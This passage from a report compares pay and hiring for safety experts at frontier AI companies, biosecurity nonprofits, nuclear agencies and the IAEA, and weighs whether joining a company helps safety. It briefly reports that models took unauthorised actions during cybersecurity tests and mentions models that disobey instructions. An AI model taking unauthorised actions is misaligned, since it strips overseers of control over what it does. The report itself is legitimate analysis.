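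Pay for posts below that one varies widely. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a biological and chemical risk researcher. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* post offers $158,400 to $320,000 plus equity to lead attempts to get dangerous biological help from the models. It requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Inference Jobs' *Biosecurity Jobs* page lists a biological safety scientist post at Anthropic at $300,000 to $320,000. Spectrum Labs' *GenAI Biosecurity Expert* (2026), a post at a smaller AI firm, pays much less for similar testing.

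| Employer | Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Genomic biosecurity scientist | $110,000–$140,000 |
| SecureBio | Metagenomics scientist | $130,000–$150,000 |
| SecureBio | Head of biosecurity response | $130,000–$170,000 |
| Spectrum Labs | Generative AI biosecurity expert | $150,000–$178,000 |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000 |
| Anthropic | Biological safety research scientist | $300,000–$320,000 |
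| OpenAI | Biological and chemical risk researcher | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Research lead, chemical and biological risk | $460,000 or more |

The Spectrum Labs range is close to the median for life scientists in business, so testing AI models for biological danger doesn't by itself bring a high salary. The large offers come from companies that earn, or expect to earn, enormous revenue from each model and could lose a great deal if a model helped cause an outbreak.

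Equity would widen the gap. The advertisements don't give its value, and OpenAI's average award of $1.5 million in 2025 may be far more than a biologist gets. But even an award a fifth that size would add $300,000 a year. That would raise the midpoint for OpenAI's researcher from $370,000 to $670,000, nearly five times the $140,000 midpoint for SecureBio's metagenomics scientist.

These companies also want the policy specialists whom drug firms ignore. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives at $245,000 to $285,000, according to Konrad. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* decides how models should respond to requests about pathogen research or chemical synthesis, and which of those requests are legitimate science. A company will now pay for the skills of someone who spent years drafting government rules on dangerous experiments. These specialists'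 job options outside government and nonprofits have probably grown more than virologists' have, because the specialists had fewer before.

AI companies still have few openings for biosecurity experts. In July 2026 Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic to prevent misuse of its models, but these covered risks ranging from explosives and nuclear weapons to financial scams. Inference Jobs listed just four biosecurity posts at frontier AI companies. Losing 20 experienced people to AI companies would barely affect drug companies, but it would matter far more to biosecurity nonprofits and government offices, some of which have only a few dozen staff.

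Governments are competing for the same skills. The UK AI Security Institute accepted applications until September 2026 for a job titled *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*. The top package in the institute's 2025 pay bands is worth about $188,500. That is more than an American microbiologist typically earns in business, but more than $100,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range.

### Have experts actually moved?

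Job advertisements show that the companies want biosecurity experts, and Axios concludes that talent is flocking to the private sector instead of government, though it doesn't count how many people have moved. Konrad writes that the large AI companies already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts. This shows that some people have moved, but not whether they did so for the pay or left biosecurity jobs. No study of biologists is equivalent to the payroll study that tracked 42,000 AI researchers.

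In the best-documented departure from a biosecurity nonprofit, Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, left in 2026 for RAND, another nonprofit. He explains in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that institutions needed help preparing for fast technological change and that SecureBio wasn't set up to do that work alone. He remains a senior adviser at SecureBio, which promoted the virologist Jasper Götting from within to succeed him.

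In the same announcement, Donoughe's colleague Ben Mueller writes that the whole AI team resisted the temptation to join a biotechnology or AI firm "in pursuit of riches". If he is right, several people with the skills frontier AI companies want chose a much lower salary. But in an announcement praising the team, he would be unlikely to mention anyone who left for a company or turned down SecureBio's offer. His remark suggests that SecureBio's managers see such companies as rivals for their staff.

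The chance to influence frontier AI models might draw a biologist to the companies that make them, but SecureBio can offer that too. Mueller says that all the frontier AI companies work with SecureBio's AI group, and several use its tests before releasing a model. METR has the same advantage but still struggles to hire.

Frontier AI companies are also customers of SecureBio, which licenses its tests to them and has carried out several large evaluation projects for them. Its detection group has received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, to cut the time it needs to spot a new pathogen from fourteen days to three (Kaufman (2026), in *Building a three-day early-warning system for novel pathogens*). At $140,000 each, that would cover a year's salary for about 120 scientists, although much of it will presumably go on collecting and sequencing samples.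 Money from the AI industry can thus help a nonprofit hire biologists, while the industry's own vacancies make them more expensive to hire.

### Federal cuts put experts on the market

Since 2025 the US government has lost biosecurity experts by pushing them out rather than by being outbid for them. By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the White House had a biosecurity team of up to 30 people, former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank rapidly after Donald Trump returned to office, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The people who replaced the team included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-time employee from RAND.

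The White House also removed all staff from its pandemic preparedness office, and revived the office only when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. Other teams working on biological threats, at the National Security Council, the Department of Homeland Security and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, closed or broke up. Most of this account comes from former officials who spoke anonymously. A White House official said the administration's commitment to biological safety was clear but didn't answer questions about the staffing changes.

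For a nonprofit that is hiring, these cuts may matter more than the pay gap with drug companies. Someone who has lost a job compares the available offers, not the median salaries in a survey. Suppose a former federal microbiologist would accept up to $20,000 less to work on pandemic prevention. If a nonprofit offers $140,000 and a drug company $173,000, the scientist joins the drug company. If investors lose interest in biotechnology and the company freezes hiring, the nonprofit gets the scientist without raising its offer. An offer of $310,000 from Anthropic would beat the nonprofit's whether or not the drug company was hiring.

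A slump in biotechnology would therefore help nonprofits compete with drug firms for scientists, but it would do little to reduce competition from frontier AI companies. Policy specialists who lost government jobs never had many prospects in biotechnology. Their main private alternative is an AI company, which may now be able to hire them for less.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security received more than 270 applications for 25 places in its 2026 fellowship (*Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*, 2025). The programme is part-time, so many of the applicants presumably had jobs and weren't looking for new ones. Still, with that many people competing to join a training programme, the field is unlikely to lack junior candidates.

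Cuts also leave those candidates fewer public-interest jobs. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year back in office, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The administration has proposed further cuts. Universities and nonprofits that depend on federal grants may be unable to hire the people the agencies let go, even if those people ask for reasonable salaries.

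By August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild its biological defences, partly because of what new AI models could do. Some of the people it needs once did this work for government pay. They have since seen whole offices close, and may now want a higher salary or stronger assurance that the job will last before they return.

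## Does industry pay draw people away from nuclear policy?

Nuclear policy depends on two groups with very different job options. Engineers and scientists can move to reactor companies, utilities or weapons contractors, typically for raises in the tens of thousands of dollars. Arms control and non-proliferation analysts have few companies to move to, and a shortage of funded posts probably limits their field more than competing job offers do. Even among engineers, pay is only part of the reason American nuclear agencies have lost so many staff since 2025.

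### What nuclear engineers earn

Nuclear engineers' median pay was $133,970 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nuclear Engineers*. The federal government pays the least of the four largest groups of employers.

| Employer | Share of nuclear engineers' jobs | Median pay | Compared with federal pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development services | 20% | $146,760 | 24% higher |
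| Engineering services | 15% | $136,400 | 15% higher |
| Nuclear power generation | 21% | $134,250 | 13% higher |
| Federal government | 17% | $118,440 | – |

An engineer who moved from the federal median salary to the median at a nuclear power company would gain about $16,000 a year, or about $28,000 in research and development. Federal engineers therefore earn 12 to 19 per cent less than their counterparts in these industries, no more than the pay discount Scott Stern found among biologists. Part of the difference may come from age and seniority, because the medians describe different people.

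The research and development group probably includes many engineers at the nuclear weapons laboratories, which companies and universities run for the government. If so, taxpayers also fund some of the best-paid jobs outside the civil service.

The survey leaves out stock and most bonuses, so it understates what a reactor start-up might offer. It also doesn't list data-centre developers separately. Their money reaches nuclear engineers partly through start-ups, many of which have formed closer ties with technology companies that need electricity for AI, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*.

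The federal pay ceiling is a much smaller obstacle in the nuclear field than in AI. A tenth of nuclear engineers earn more than $196,290, and the ordinary ceiling in 2026 is $197,200. An agency can therefore match the salaries of roughly nine in ten engineers, if it can place them in a high enough grade.

But nuclear engineering is a small occupation, with only 16,600 jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects almost no growth by 2035 and about 800 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. If one company hired 200 nuclear engineers, that would equal a quarter of a normal year's openings. The forecast assumes that few new reactors will be built. If the current start-ups succeed, competition for engineers could become much stronger than these salaries suggest.

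### Who left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and inspects them for safety. Its staff are useful to reactor companies because they know how the commission judges an application.

The NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026) gives the fullest account of recent departures. Between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, 510 permanent employees left and 59 joined. About 340 of the 510 retired. Most of the other 170 resigned, and a few transferred to other agencies.

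In 2025 the NRC projected that 291 people, or 10.8 per cent of its staff, would leave during the fiscal year, which implies a workforce of about 2,700. For a workforce of that size, the 510 departures amount to about 14 per cent of staff a year, twice the commission's usual 7 per cent. Departures other than retirements come to less than 5 per cent a year.

Jennifer Golder, the commission's head of personnel, told the commissioners that a wave of senior leaders had retired or left for industry. She didn't say how many had done each. A regulator can also retire and then take a company job, and the federal pension makes that attractive. Someone who retires at 62 after 30 years' service typically gets a pension of about a third of their final salary. An engineer on $190,000 who retired on those terms could take a company job at the same salary and receive about $250,000 a year in total, so the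 company wouldn't have to outbid the commission.

The pay gap alone is unlikely to explain why departures doubled. Annual attrition at the NRC reached 10 per cent or more in only four or five of the past 20 years. Two things changed in 2025: reactor start-ups were attracting money, and the government was trying to shrink its workforce. The government offered employees several months' pay to resign, and 112 of the 510 who left took the offer.

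In exit surveys, employees leaving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission named remote work, stress and pay as their main reasons. The commission had called staff back to the office in 2025. It was also rewriting its regulations under White House leadership, reorganising its departments and preparing to review reactor designs within 18 months, E&E News reports. Twice as many employees contacted the office that handles discrimination complaints in 2025 as in 2024. Someone who leaves because of stress may still choose the job that pays most, so a company that pays well can gain staff who left for other reasons.

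The upheaval may also put off recruits. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, told Axios (2025) that people had become less likely to join because they worried about job security. A source who knows the commission well told Axios that reactor companies feared disorder there would delay their projects. The Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* reports that an executive named Robinson doubted the commission had enough people to handle dozens of applications. A company gains by hiring an experienced reviewer from the commission, but this may lengthen the wait for licences across the industry.

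A hiring freeze prevented the commission from replacing most of the people it lost. The government lifted the freeze for the NRC in January 2026, and by late April another 56 people had been chosen or were due to return. Filling a post now takes about 100 days, down from 130. LawAI found that the faster federal hiring methods take three to six months.

New graduates can replace only some of those who left. The commission's apprenticeship scheme, which trains beginners for 18 months, was due to take 30 people in July 2026, its largest group so far, but a workforce of 2,700 loses about 190 people a year at the usual rate of attrition. Apprentices can't immediately do the work of a reviewer with decades of experience. Commissioner Matthew Marzano said the workforce was the smallest in well over a decade while the volume of work had never been higher. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September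 2026, says the commission expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors and needs to improve how it assesses staffing.

### What the ADVANCE Act allows

In July 2024 Congress gave the commission new hiring and pay powers in the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up the licensing of reactors. U.S. Congress' *118th Congress Public Law 67* sets these limits:

| Power | Limit |
|---|---|
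| Appoint exceptionally well-qualified people directly | 210 in post at any one time |
| Appoint such people for up to four years | 20 a year |
| Set specialists' salaries outside the usual pay scale | Level III of the federal executive scale, about $209,600 in 2026 |
| Pay a signing bonus to people appointed directly | $25,000, once |
| Pay a bonus for exceptional performance | $25,000, at most once every five years |

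The commission can use its salary power to keep existing specialists as well as to recruit new ones. But the new maximum is only about $12,400, or 6 per cent, above the ordinary federal ceiling. The signing bonus is more useful, because it would make up for the $16,000 annual gap between median federal and power-company pay for about a year and a half. After that, the recruit would again be earning less than at a power company.

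None of these powers applies to the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top managers, so the Act does little to stop companies from hiring the senior leaders whose loss Golder described.

The power to appoint people directly also adds less than it seems to, because most NRC jobs have been exempt from the government's competitive hiring system since Congress created the commission in 1974, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. By granting the power, Congress was partly telling the commission to make better use of the hiring freedom it already had.

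Mike King, who runs the commission's operations, said at the 2026 briefing that larger retention payments for senior staff were running into legal limits on total pay. Suppose a specialist earns the ordinary maximum of $197,200 and receives a retention payment of a quarter of salary ($49,300) and a $25,000 performance bonus. The total would be $271,500, but a federal employee's pay for the year is usually limited to $253,100, so the commission couldn't pay the full amount that year. Such limits also narrow the pay gap between senior staff and their managers, which weakens the incentive to take a harder job.

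The Act has barely had a fair test. The commission had 180 days, until early January 2025, to carry out its plan for using the powers, and the government-wide hiring freeze began later that month. In May 2026 the commission was planning to use direct hiring for trainee resident inspectors, who work at reactor sites, and for 11 other technical roles.

Evidence on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new hiring and pay powers should eventually be better than the evidence on the FDA's powers under the Cures Act. The ADVANCE Act requires the commission to publish yearly figures on hiring, vacancies and pay, including how many people it has appointed or paid under the new powers. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, the commission has begun to report hiring and pay data. By September 2033, a year before the powers are due to expire, GAO must also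 judge whether they worked.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains American nuclear weapons and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Its civil servants oversee a far larger contractor workforce. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), about 59,000 contractor employees work at eight government-owned sites, including the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

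GAO examined the contractors' recruitment in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). Between 2018 and 2022, every site that tracked staffing levels filled at least 93 per cent of its planned posts, and candidates accepted 80 to 93 per cent of job offers. These figures give little sign that private companies were drawing large numbers of staff away from the laboratories. The staffing figures may overstate how well the sites were staffed, though, because contractors set their own staffing plans and can change them during the year to fit their budgets. Some jobs were also much harder to fill than others. Contractors reported few experienced candidates for critical occupations such as nuclear engineering, and only American citizens can get the security clearance needed to work on weapons.

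One contractor told GAO that it could match rivals' base salaries but not their bonuses and stock options. METR faces the same problem with frontier AI companies, on a larger scale. The contractors are private firms, universities and other organisations, but NNSA covers their costs and must approve unusual raises or new benefits for their staff. NNSA aims to decide within 60 days, but one contractor said a decision could take three to six months, by which time a candidate might have taken another offer. NNSA didn't keep the records needed to check this.

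Some evidence suggests that raises helped keep staff. When more contractor staff began leaving after the pandemic, NNSA allowed pay increases in mid-2022. Attrition fell from over 10 per cent to around 8 per cent in 2023, and NNSA officials credited the raises. But attrition fell in the rest of government and in industry at the same time, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the raises.

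Location and working conditions also matter, so matching a rival's salary may not be enough. Two contractors blamed remote sites or high living costs for their difficulties, and another blamed local crime and poor schools. Staff can't take classified work home, so the laboratories can't offer remote work as freely as a software company can.

### The civil servants who oversee the contractors

NNSA has had more trouble keeping its federal employees. GAO's companion report, also titled *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), covers the roughly 1,800 civil servants who manage the agency's programmes and supervise its contractors. Around 1,700 people left between 2013 and 2022, and NNSA hired 1,736, so hiring did little more than replace those who left. Since 2019, more people have left by choice than have retired.

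Officials in more than half of NNSA's 23 offices told GAO that competing employers' pay and benefits were hard to match or made it harder to recruit and keep staff. These employers include NNSA's contractors. An engineer can leave the agency for a laboratory it oversees and keep working on the same weapons programme, perhaps for a higher salary. This weakens the government's ability to check the contractor's work, but the expert still works on nuclear weapons.

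NNSA had ways to compete but used them sparingly. Since December 2023 it has been able to fill up to 1,200 specialist posts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries that reflect experience. It can also pay recruits and existing staff incentives, usually worth up to a quarter of their salary. From 2013 to 2022 it spent just over $3.6 million on such payments, or about $200 per employee per year. Higher spending might have kept more people, but GAO found that NNSA didn't regularly assess whether its efforts to recruit and keep staff worked.

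As well as pay, departing staff complained about teams that were too small for their work and jobs that left too little time for family life. When one person leaves for a better salary, the others have more to do, and another may then leave because of the workload.

NNSA also had too few posts, so it could not have hired everyone it believed it needed even if every candidate had preferred it to industry. An internal study in 2020 found that the agency needed about 200 more people than it planned to request in its budgets up to 2026. Officials blamed spending limits set by the Energy Department and the White House, and Congress usually gave the agency slightly less than it asked for. The law also capped its staff numbers until 2023.

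### Dismissals in 2025

In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed around 300 NNSA employees (Flatoff, 2025, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*). That was about one in six of the agency's federal employees, based on the 2022 headcount. The agency's acting director withdrew many of the dismissals within days (E&E News, *DOE fires and then rehires nuclear staff*). The Energy Department said the people affected were probationary staff in mainly administrative and clerical jobs. Democrats and some current and former employees disputed the department's estimate of how many had lost their jobs.

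NNSA kept losing staff after that episode. By October 2026 it had lost more employees than it had recently gained and had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security (Newhouse, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, 2026). Newhouse draws on a GAO report, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, which describes the agency's current workload as its largest since the Cold War. In April the head of NNSA told legislators that he planned to hire about 100 federal employees (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Williams*, 2026).

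The Energy Department's nuclear clean-up office lost even more of its staff. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) puts the office's vacancy rate at 45 per cent at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, up from 17 per cent in GAO's 2024 report. Almost half of the vacancies were in critical jobs such as nuclear safety. Private pay can't have risen enough in that time to explain the increase.

Dismissals could still make the pay gap matter more. Before 2025, an engineer might have accepted $16,000 less for a secure federal job. If that engineer now sees the job as no more secure than one at a utility, the government has lost one of its main advantages and may have to offer more money.

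### Analysts whom few companies want

An arms control analyst might study how inspectors could confirm that a country has dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. Others track missile deployments, advise on sanctions or look for ways to stop a crisis from escalating. These analysts work mainly for governments, universities and nonprofits such as the Arms Control Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Utilities have no use for most of this knowledge because it doesn't help them sell electricity.

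No official pay series covers nuclear policy analysts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports the pay of nuclear engineers but has no category for nuclear policy. In the 2023 survey of people with doctorates, the nearest field is political science, which is far too broad. Nonprofits' tax filings leave out the pay of many junior staff. None of these sources is good enough to calculate a pay gap for analysts like the one for engineers.

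NNSA runs a graduate fellowship that gives master's and doctoral students technical and policy experience in national security. GAO found that about 35 per cent of fellows in three recent groups took federal jobs at NNSA. Most of the others joined NNSA contractors or bodies with ties to national security, such as the Defense Department and the State Department, so few seem to have left publicly funded security work. However, the fellowship attracts people who already want such careers, and GAO doesn't say what other offers they had.

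Defence companies compete for some nuclear specialists. GAO says NNSA competes for staff with the defence industry, the Defense Department and its own contractors. It also cites a 2023 congressional commission, which found that many experienced people had left NNSA for better-paid or more attractive industries. Neither finding separates policy analysts from engineers, project managers or cybersecurity staff. Consulting firms also hire people who understand deterrence or nuclear security, often for government contracts, but nobody publishes how many they hire.

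Frontier AI companies are the newest employers to compete for nuclear policy experts. A few of their job openings in misuse prevention cover nuclear weapons or accept nuclear experience. A specialist in how terrorists might obtain nuclear material would be a much more plausible candidate for these jobs than an expert on missile treaty limits. These few openings don't show that AI companies are drawing many people out of nuclear policy.

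### Fewer grants, fewer posts

The MacArthur Foundation was for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field, then made a last round of grants to help organisations adjust. Its departure reduced the money available for analysts but did not change what companies were willing to pay them.

A funding cut matters more than a modest pay gap. Suppose an institute has a grant of $900,000 a year and each analyst costs $150,000, including benefits and office costs. It can employ six people. If the grant falls to $450,000, three have to go, even if all six would stay at their present salaries. If a consulting firm then hires one of the three, a record of career moves will show an analyst going to industry, although the firm didn't outbid the institute.

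Other funders still support the field. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and Ploughshares were already making nuclear grants when MacArthur left, and newer grantmakers such as Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge have since joined them. The effect on employment depends on whether these grants fund lasting posts. A two-year grant may cover a project without giving the analyst who runs it a reason to turn down a permanent job elsewhere.

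Employers could use their own records to tell whether companies are outbidding them or the field has too few posts. If companies were outbidding them, candidates would refuse offers, posts would stay vacant and salaries would rise. If the field had too few posts, each vacancy would attract many qualified applicants, and trained people would leave after failing to find work. Nuclear policy organisations could collect these figures cheaply, and they would be more informative than a comparison of salaries. The answer may also differ by seniority, since an institute could have a hundred applicants for a research assistant's job and hardly any for a post that requires 20 years of treaty experience.

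### Time limits at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. It recruits nuclear engineers and policy specialists from around the world. It follows the United Nations pay system, which sets a professional's salary by grade and step and adjusts it for local living costs.

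Most staff pay no national income tax on their IAEA salaries, so comparing those salaries directly with company pay understates their value. If someone would owe a quarter of a company salary in tax, $120,000 tax-free is worth as much as $160,000 from the company. Eligible staff who move to Vienna can also get help with rent and school fees. How well IAEA pay competes with industry varies by country, since the same salary may be a large raise for an engineer from a poorer country and a pay cut for one from an American reactor company.

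The agency also limits how long most professionals can stay, normally to seven years, with some exceptions. If everyone served the full seven, about 14 per cent would leave each year, twice the NRC's usual rate, even if industry hired none of them. The rule lets more countries place people at the agency and keeps its technical knowledge current. But an inspector who has spent years learning how a particular country runs its nuclear sites may have to leave just when that experience is most useful.

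A higher salary wouldn't remove this limit, though it might persuade more people to accept a temporary job. Candidates also have to consider where they would work next. An engineer can usually return to a utility or a national laboratory, but a safeguards analyst needs a government, university or nonprofit with a vacancy. If none is hiring when the contract in Vienna ends, the analyst may leave the field.

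## Is it a loss to safety when an expert takes a company job?

A pay gap harms safety only if it draws experts away from jobs where they would have done more good. A researcher who joins Anthropic may do useful safety work there, and someone equally able may take the nonprofit job instead. In AI safety, the move is most likely to be a loss when a senior person leaves a small organisation that can't replace them. For biologists and nuclear regulators, whether the move is a loss depends more on what the company hires them to do.

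### Who would do the work otherwise?

An expert's contribution in a job is the difference between their work and that of whoever would have had the job instead. Suppose a safety researcher has offers from a frontier AI company and from a nonprofit that tests the company's models. Suppose also that the researcher's work would be worth 10 points a year to safety at the company and 7 at the nonprofit, and that the work of the company's runner-up would be worth 8. The effect of joining the company then depends on whom the nonprofit can hire instead.

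| What the nonprofit does | Gain at the company | Loss at the nonprofit | Net effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the post empty | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Hires someone whose work is worth 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Hires someone whose work is worth 6 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The researcher's own work is worth more at the company in all three cases, but the move helps safety only in the last. These totals leave out any work the company's second-choice candidate does elsewhere. If that person takes another safety job that would have stayed empty and does work worth 3 points there, every total rises by 3.

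METR, which has money for posts it can't fill, is close to the first case. A nonprofit that needs a junior researcher is closer to the last, since junior candidates are plentiful. Company posts vary too. OpenAI's vacancy for a research lead on chemical and biological risk was still open after about six months, so an expert who took it might have added far more than one who narrowly beat a good runner-up for another post.

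### The case for working inside a company

Some safety research is much easier with a company's models and computers. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* gives several examples: measuring whether a safeguard stops a particular threat, building deliberately flawed models to test safety methods on, and finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. An outsider can usually send questions to a company's newest model but can't retrain it.

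Employees can also influence the product directly. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he led research on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. The document is meant to guide Claude with every user, so changing one paragraph can affect a great many conversations.

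In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith says his background suits him unusually well to the work at Anthropic. This partly implies that the next candidate would have been less suited, since few other people have spent years thinking about the character and motives of AI systems. He also expected to learn how safety methods work in practice after writing about them from a distance. He does not say what he might have done elsewhere, though he says that much of his uncertainty is about that. His essay therefore makes a good case for the Anthropic job without showing that it was better than the alternative.

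Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that better instructions might achieve little, since most of the catastrophic danger may come from models that disobey them. He answers that a model could also do great harm by following badly chosen instructions, and that the content of the instructions affects other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

A more basic objection is that an employee normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so a good person at a harmful company may do harm. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual credibility. He is less sure of this than he would like, and wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing such things even if they badly damaged its business. He also points out that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic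 has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead, which is the replacement question applied to a whole company.

Employees can also put pressure on their managers. The open letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026 called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response. Both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, so the letter's effect is hard to judge. They were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

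A letter with 1,300 signatures is also weak evidence of what one more worried employee can do. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, described a mood of near resignation among colleagues, who accepted the race between companies and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. He had just quit, so he may have noticed this mood more than those who stayed did.

### What employees give up

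An employee who discovers something alarming generally can't publish it without the company's consent. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed that it would have to approve what he writes about his work there, but that he could write about AI in general if he made clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects confidentiality, social pressure and lack of time to limit what he writes, and says a serious loss of freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave. A less well-known recruit may not be able to negotiate such terms.

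Equity could also distort an employee's judgement. Anthropic spends an average of about $830,000 a year per employee on stock, or $3.3 million over four years. If the company delayed a dangerous model and its share price fell by a tenth, an employee holding that much stock would lose about $330,000, more than twice a typical salary for a SecureBio scientist. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall. When a reader objected to the conflict of interest, he replied that he would accept the equity for now because the sum was too large to turn down casually.

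He also worries that colleagues who mostly agree with one another may change his views, and that outsiders may take his presence as an endorsement. He doesn't want to give that impression, because he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks a wiser world would not yet let any company try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He is also concerned that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent, and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

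### Why lawmakers need experts outside

Bharat Chandar and Frazier look at this concentration from the university side. They have watched colleagues leave Stanford and the University of Texas for the companies, which they call the "Silicon Tower", a play on "ivory tower". They worry that as professors and students leave, society loses the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. An expert's move to a company then causes a loss that doesn't appear in a count of research papers, because legislators can no longer consult that person as an outsider.

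For example, Frazier doubted that many people could answer the technical questions raised by the Massachusetts audit bill. If nearly all the people who can answer them work for the companies, legislators will have to ask company staff how strictly to audit the companies. The staff might answer honestly, but legislators would have no good way to check.

Some academics try to work in both universities and industry. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names four who joined AI companies while on leave from their universities. One of them joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026, and Anthropic said the academic would serve as an independent expert. Such arrangements spread knowledge of the newest systems, but they also let a company benefit from the authority of an outside expert. Technology companies have also not always published what their researchers found.

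Working outside a company doesn't guarantee independence either. Nonprofit employees can own shares in AI companies. METR refuses donations from AI companies but depends on them for access to unreleased models, and the companies could withdraw that access. Outsiders without it may be independent, but their knowledge of the models may be some months out of date.

### Geoffrey Irving's argument for leaving

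Irving has worked for companies, a government and now a nonprofit. After leaving the UK AI Security Institute, he cofounded Resolution, which studies how to keep superintelligent systems under control. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked him in an interview whether worried researchers who stay at AI companies are making a mistake. He replied that "on the margin they are in fact wrong, and many of them should leave".

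Irving's reason is diminishing returns. The companies already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government body or nonprofit. He thinks people overlook this because they see their own research as unique, even though the company would partly make up for their absence. He adds that it would probably be bad if every safety researcher left for government at once.

Irving also says that a government post, unlike a company job, puts experts close to national security officials and policymakers and gets them a hearing from other governments. He says that when the British institute presented its research abroad together with METR's, foreign officials took the work more seriously than they would have if METR had presented alone.

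Irving's argument is strongest for senior posts that only one person can hold. The British institute, for example, has one research director and has been looking for a new one. If a strong candidate instead became one more senior researcher at OpenAI, the institute might end up with a much weaker director or none, and this would affect everyone the director would have guided. A company with dozens of senior researchers, by contrast, can share out the work of one who leaves. The argument is weaker for beginners, whom a public-interest employer can replace more easily.

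Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, makes a similar appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany, but he says it lacks time and people. Both men run organisations that want to hire the people they are addressing, though that doesn't make them wrong. Irving had reached part of this view before he founded Resolution, telling Time in 2024 that even companies that wanted to put safety ahead of economic pressure could not easily do so.

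### How many people at the companies work on safety?

Irving's case depends on how many safety staff the companies already have. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. If there were 300 and they all worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would make up about 3 per cent of the two companies' roughly 9,300 employees. Any such count depends on whether a company includes the engineers who block misuse, the security team and the policy staff.

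Olson thinks the number is alarmingly small, while Irving thinks the companies have plenty of safety researchers compared with everyone else. Both can be right, because a group of 300 is tiny next to the staff who make models more powerful but more than eight times the size of METR. One more researcher would increase the company group by about 0.3 per cent and METR by about 3 per cent.

Those percentages don't settle where the researcher would do more good. If the company's models and computers make each safety researcher several times more productive, the three-hundredth may still achieve more than METR's thirty-sixth. The stronger reason to prefer METR is that it checks the companies' work from outside, which they can't do themselves.

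### Recruits who come for the money

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern that new recruits are joining for the money instead of the mission, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Anthropic seems to be trying to screen such people out. One applicant recalled being asked in an interview how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares became worthless. Two former employees told Axios that the question had been added recently.

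Interview answers probably reveal little about candidates' commitment, because candidates know what the company wants to hear, some pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and candid answers may count against them. A poster on an anonymous workplace site claimed to have told an interviewer that they would be unhappy if the shares went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

If Amodei is right about the recruits, the runner-up for a safety post is more likely to be someone who cares mainly about the shares, so a committed expert adds more by taking the post. But the expert will have fewer allies when a safety measure threatens the share price. Which effect matters more probably depends on the post. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities can do good work among indifferent colleagues, but someone who hopes to persuade the company to delay a release needs their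 colleagues' support.

### A biologist at a DNA company

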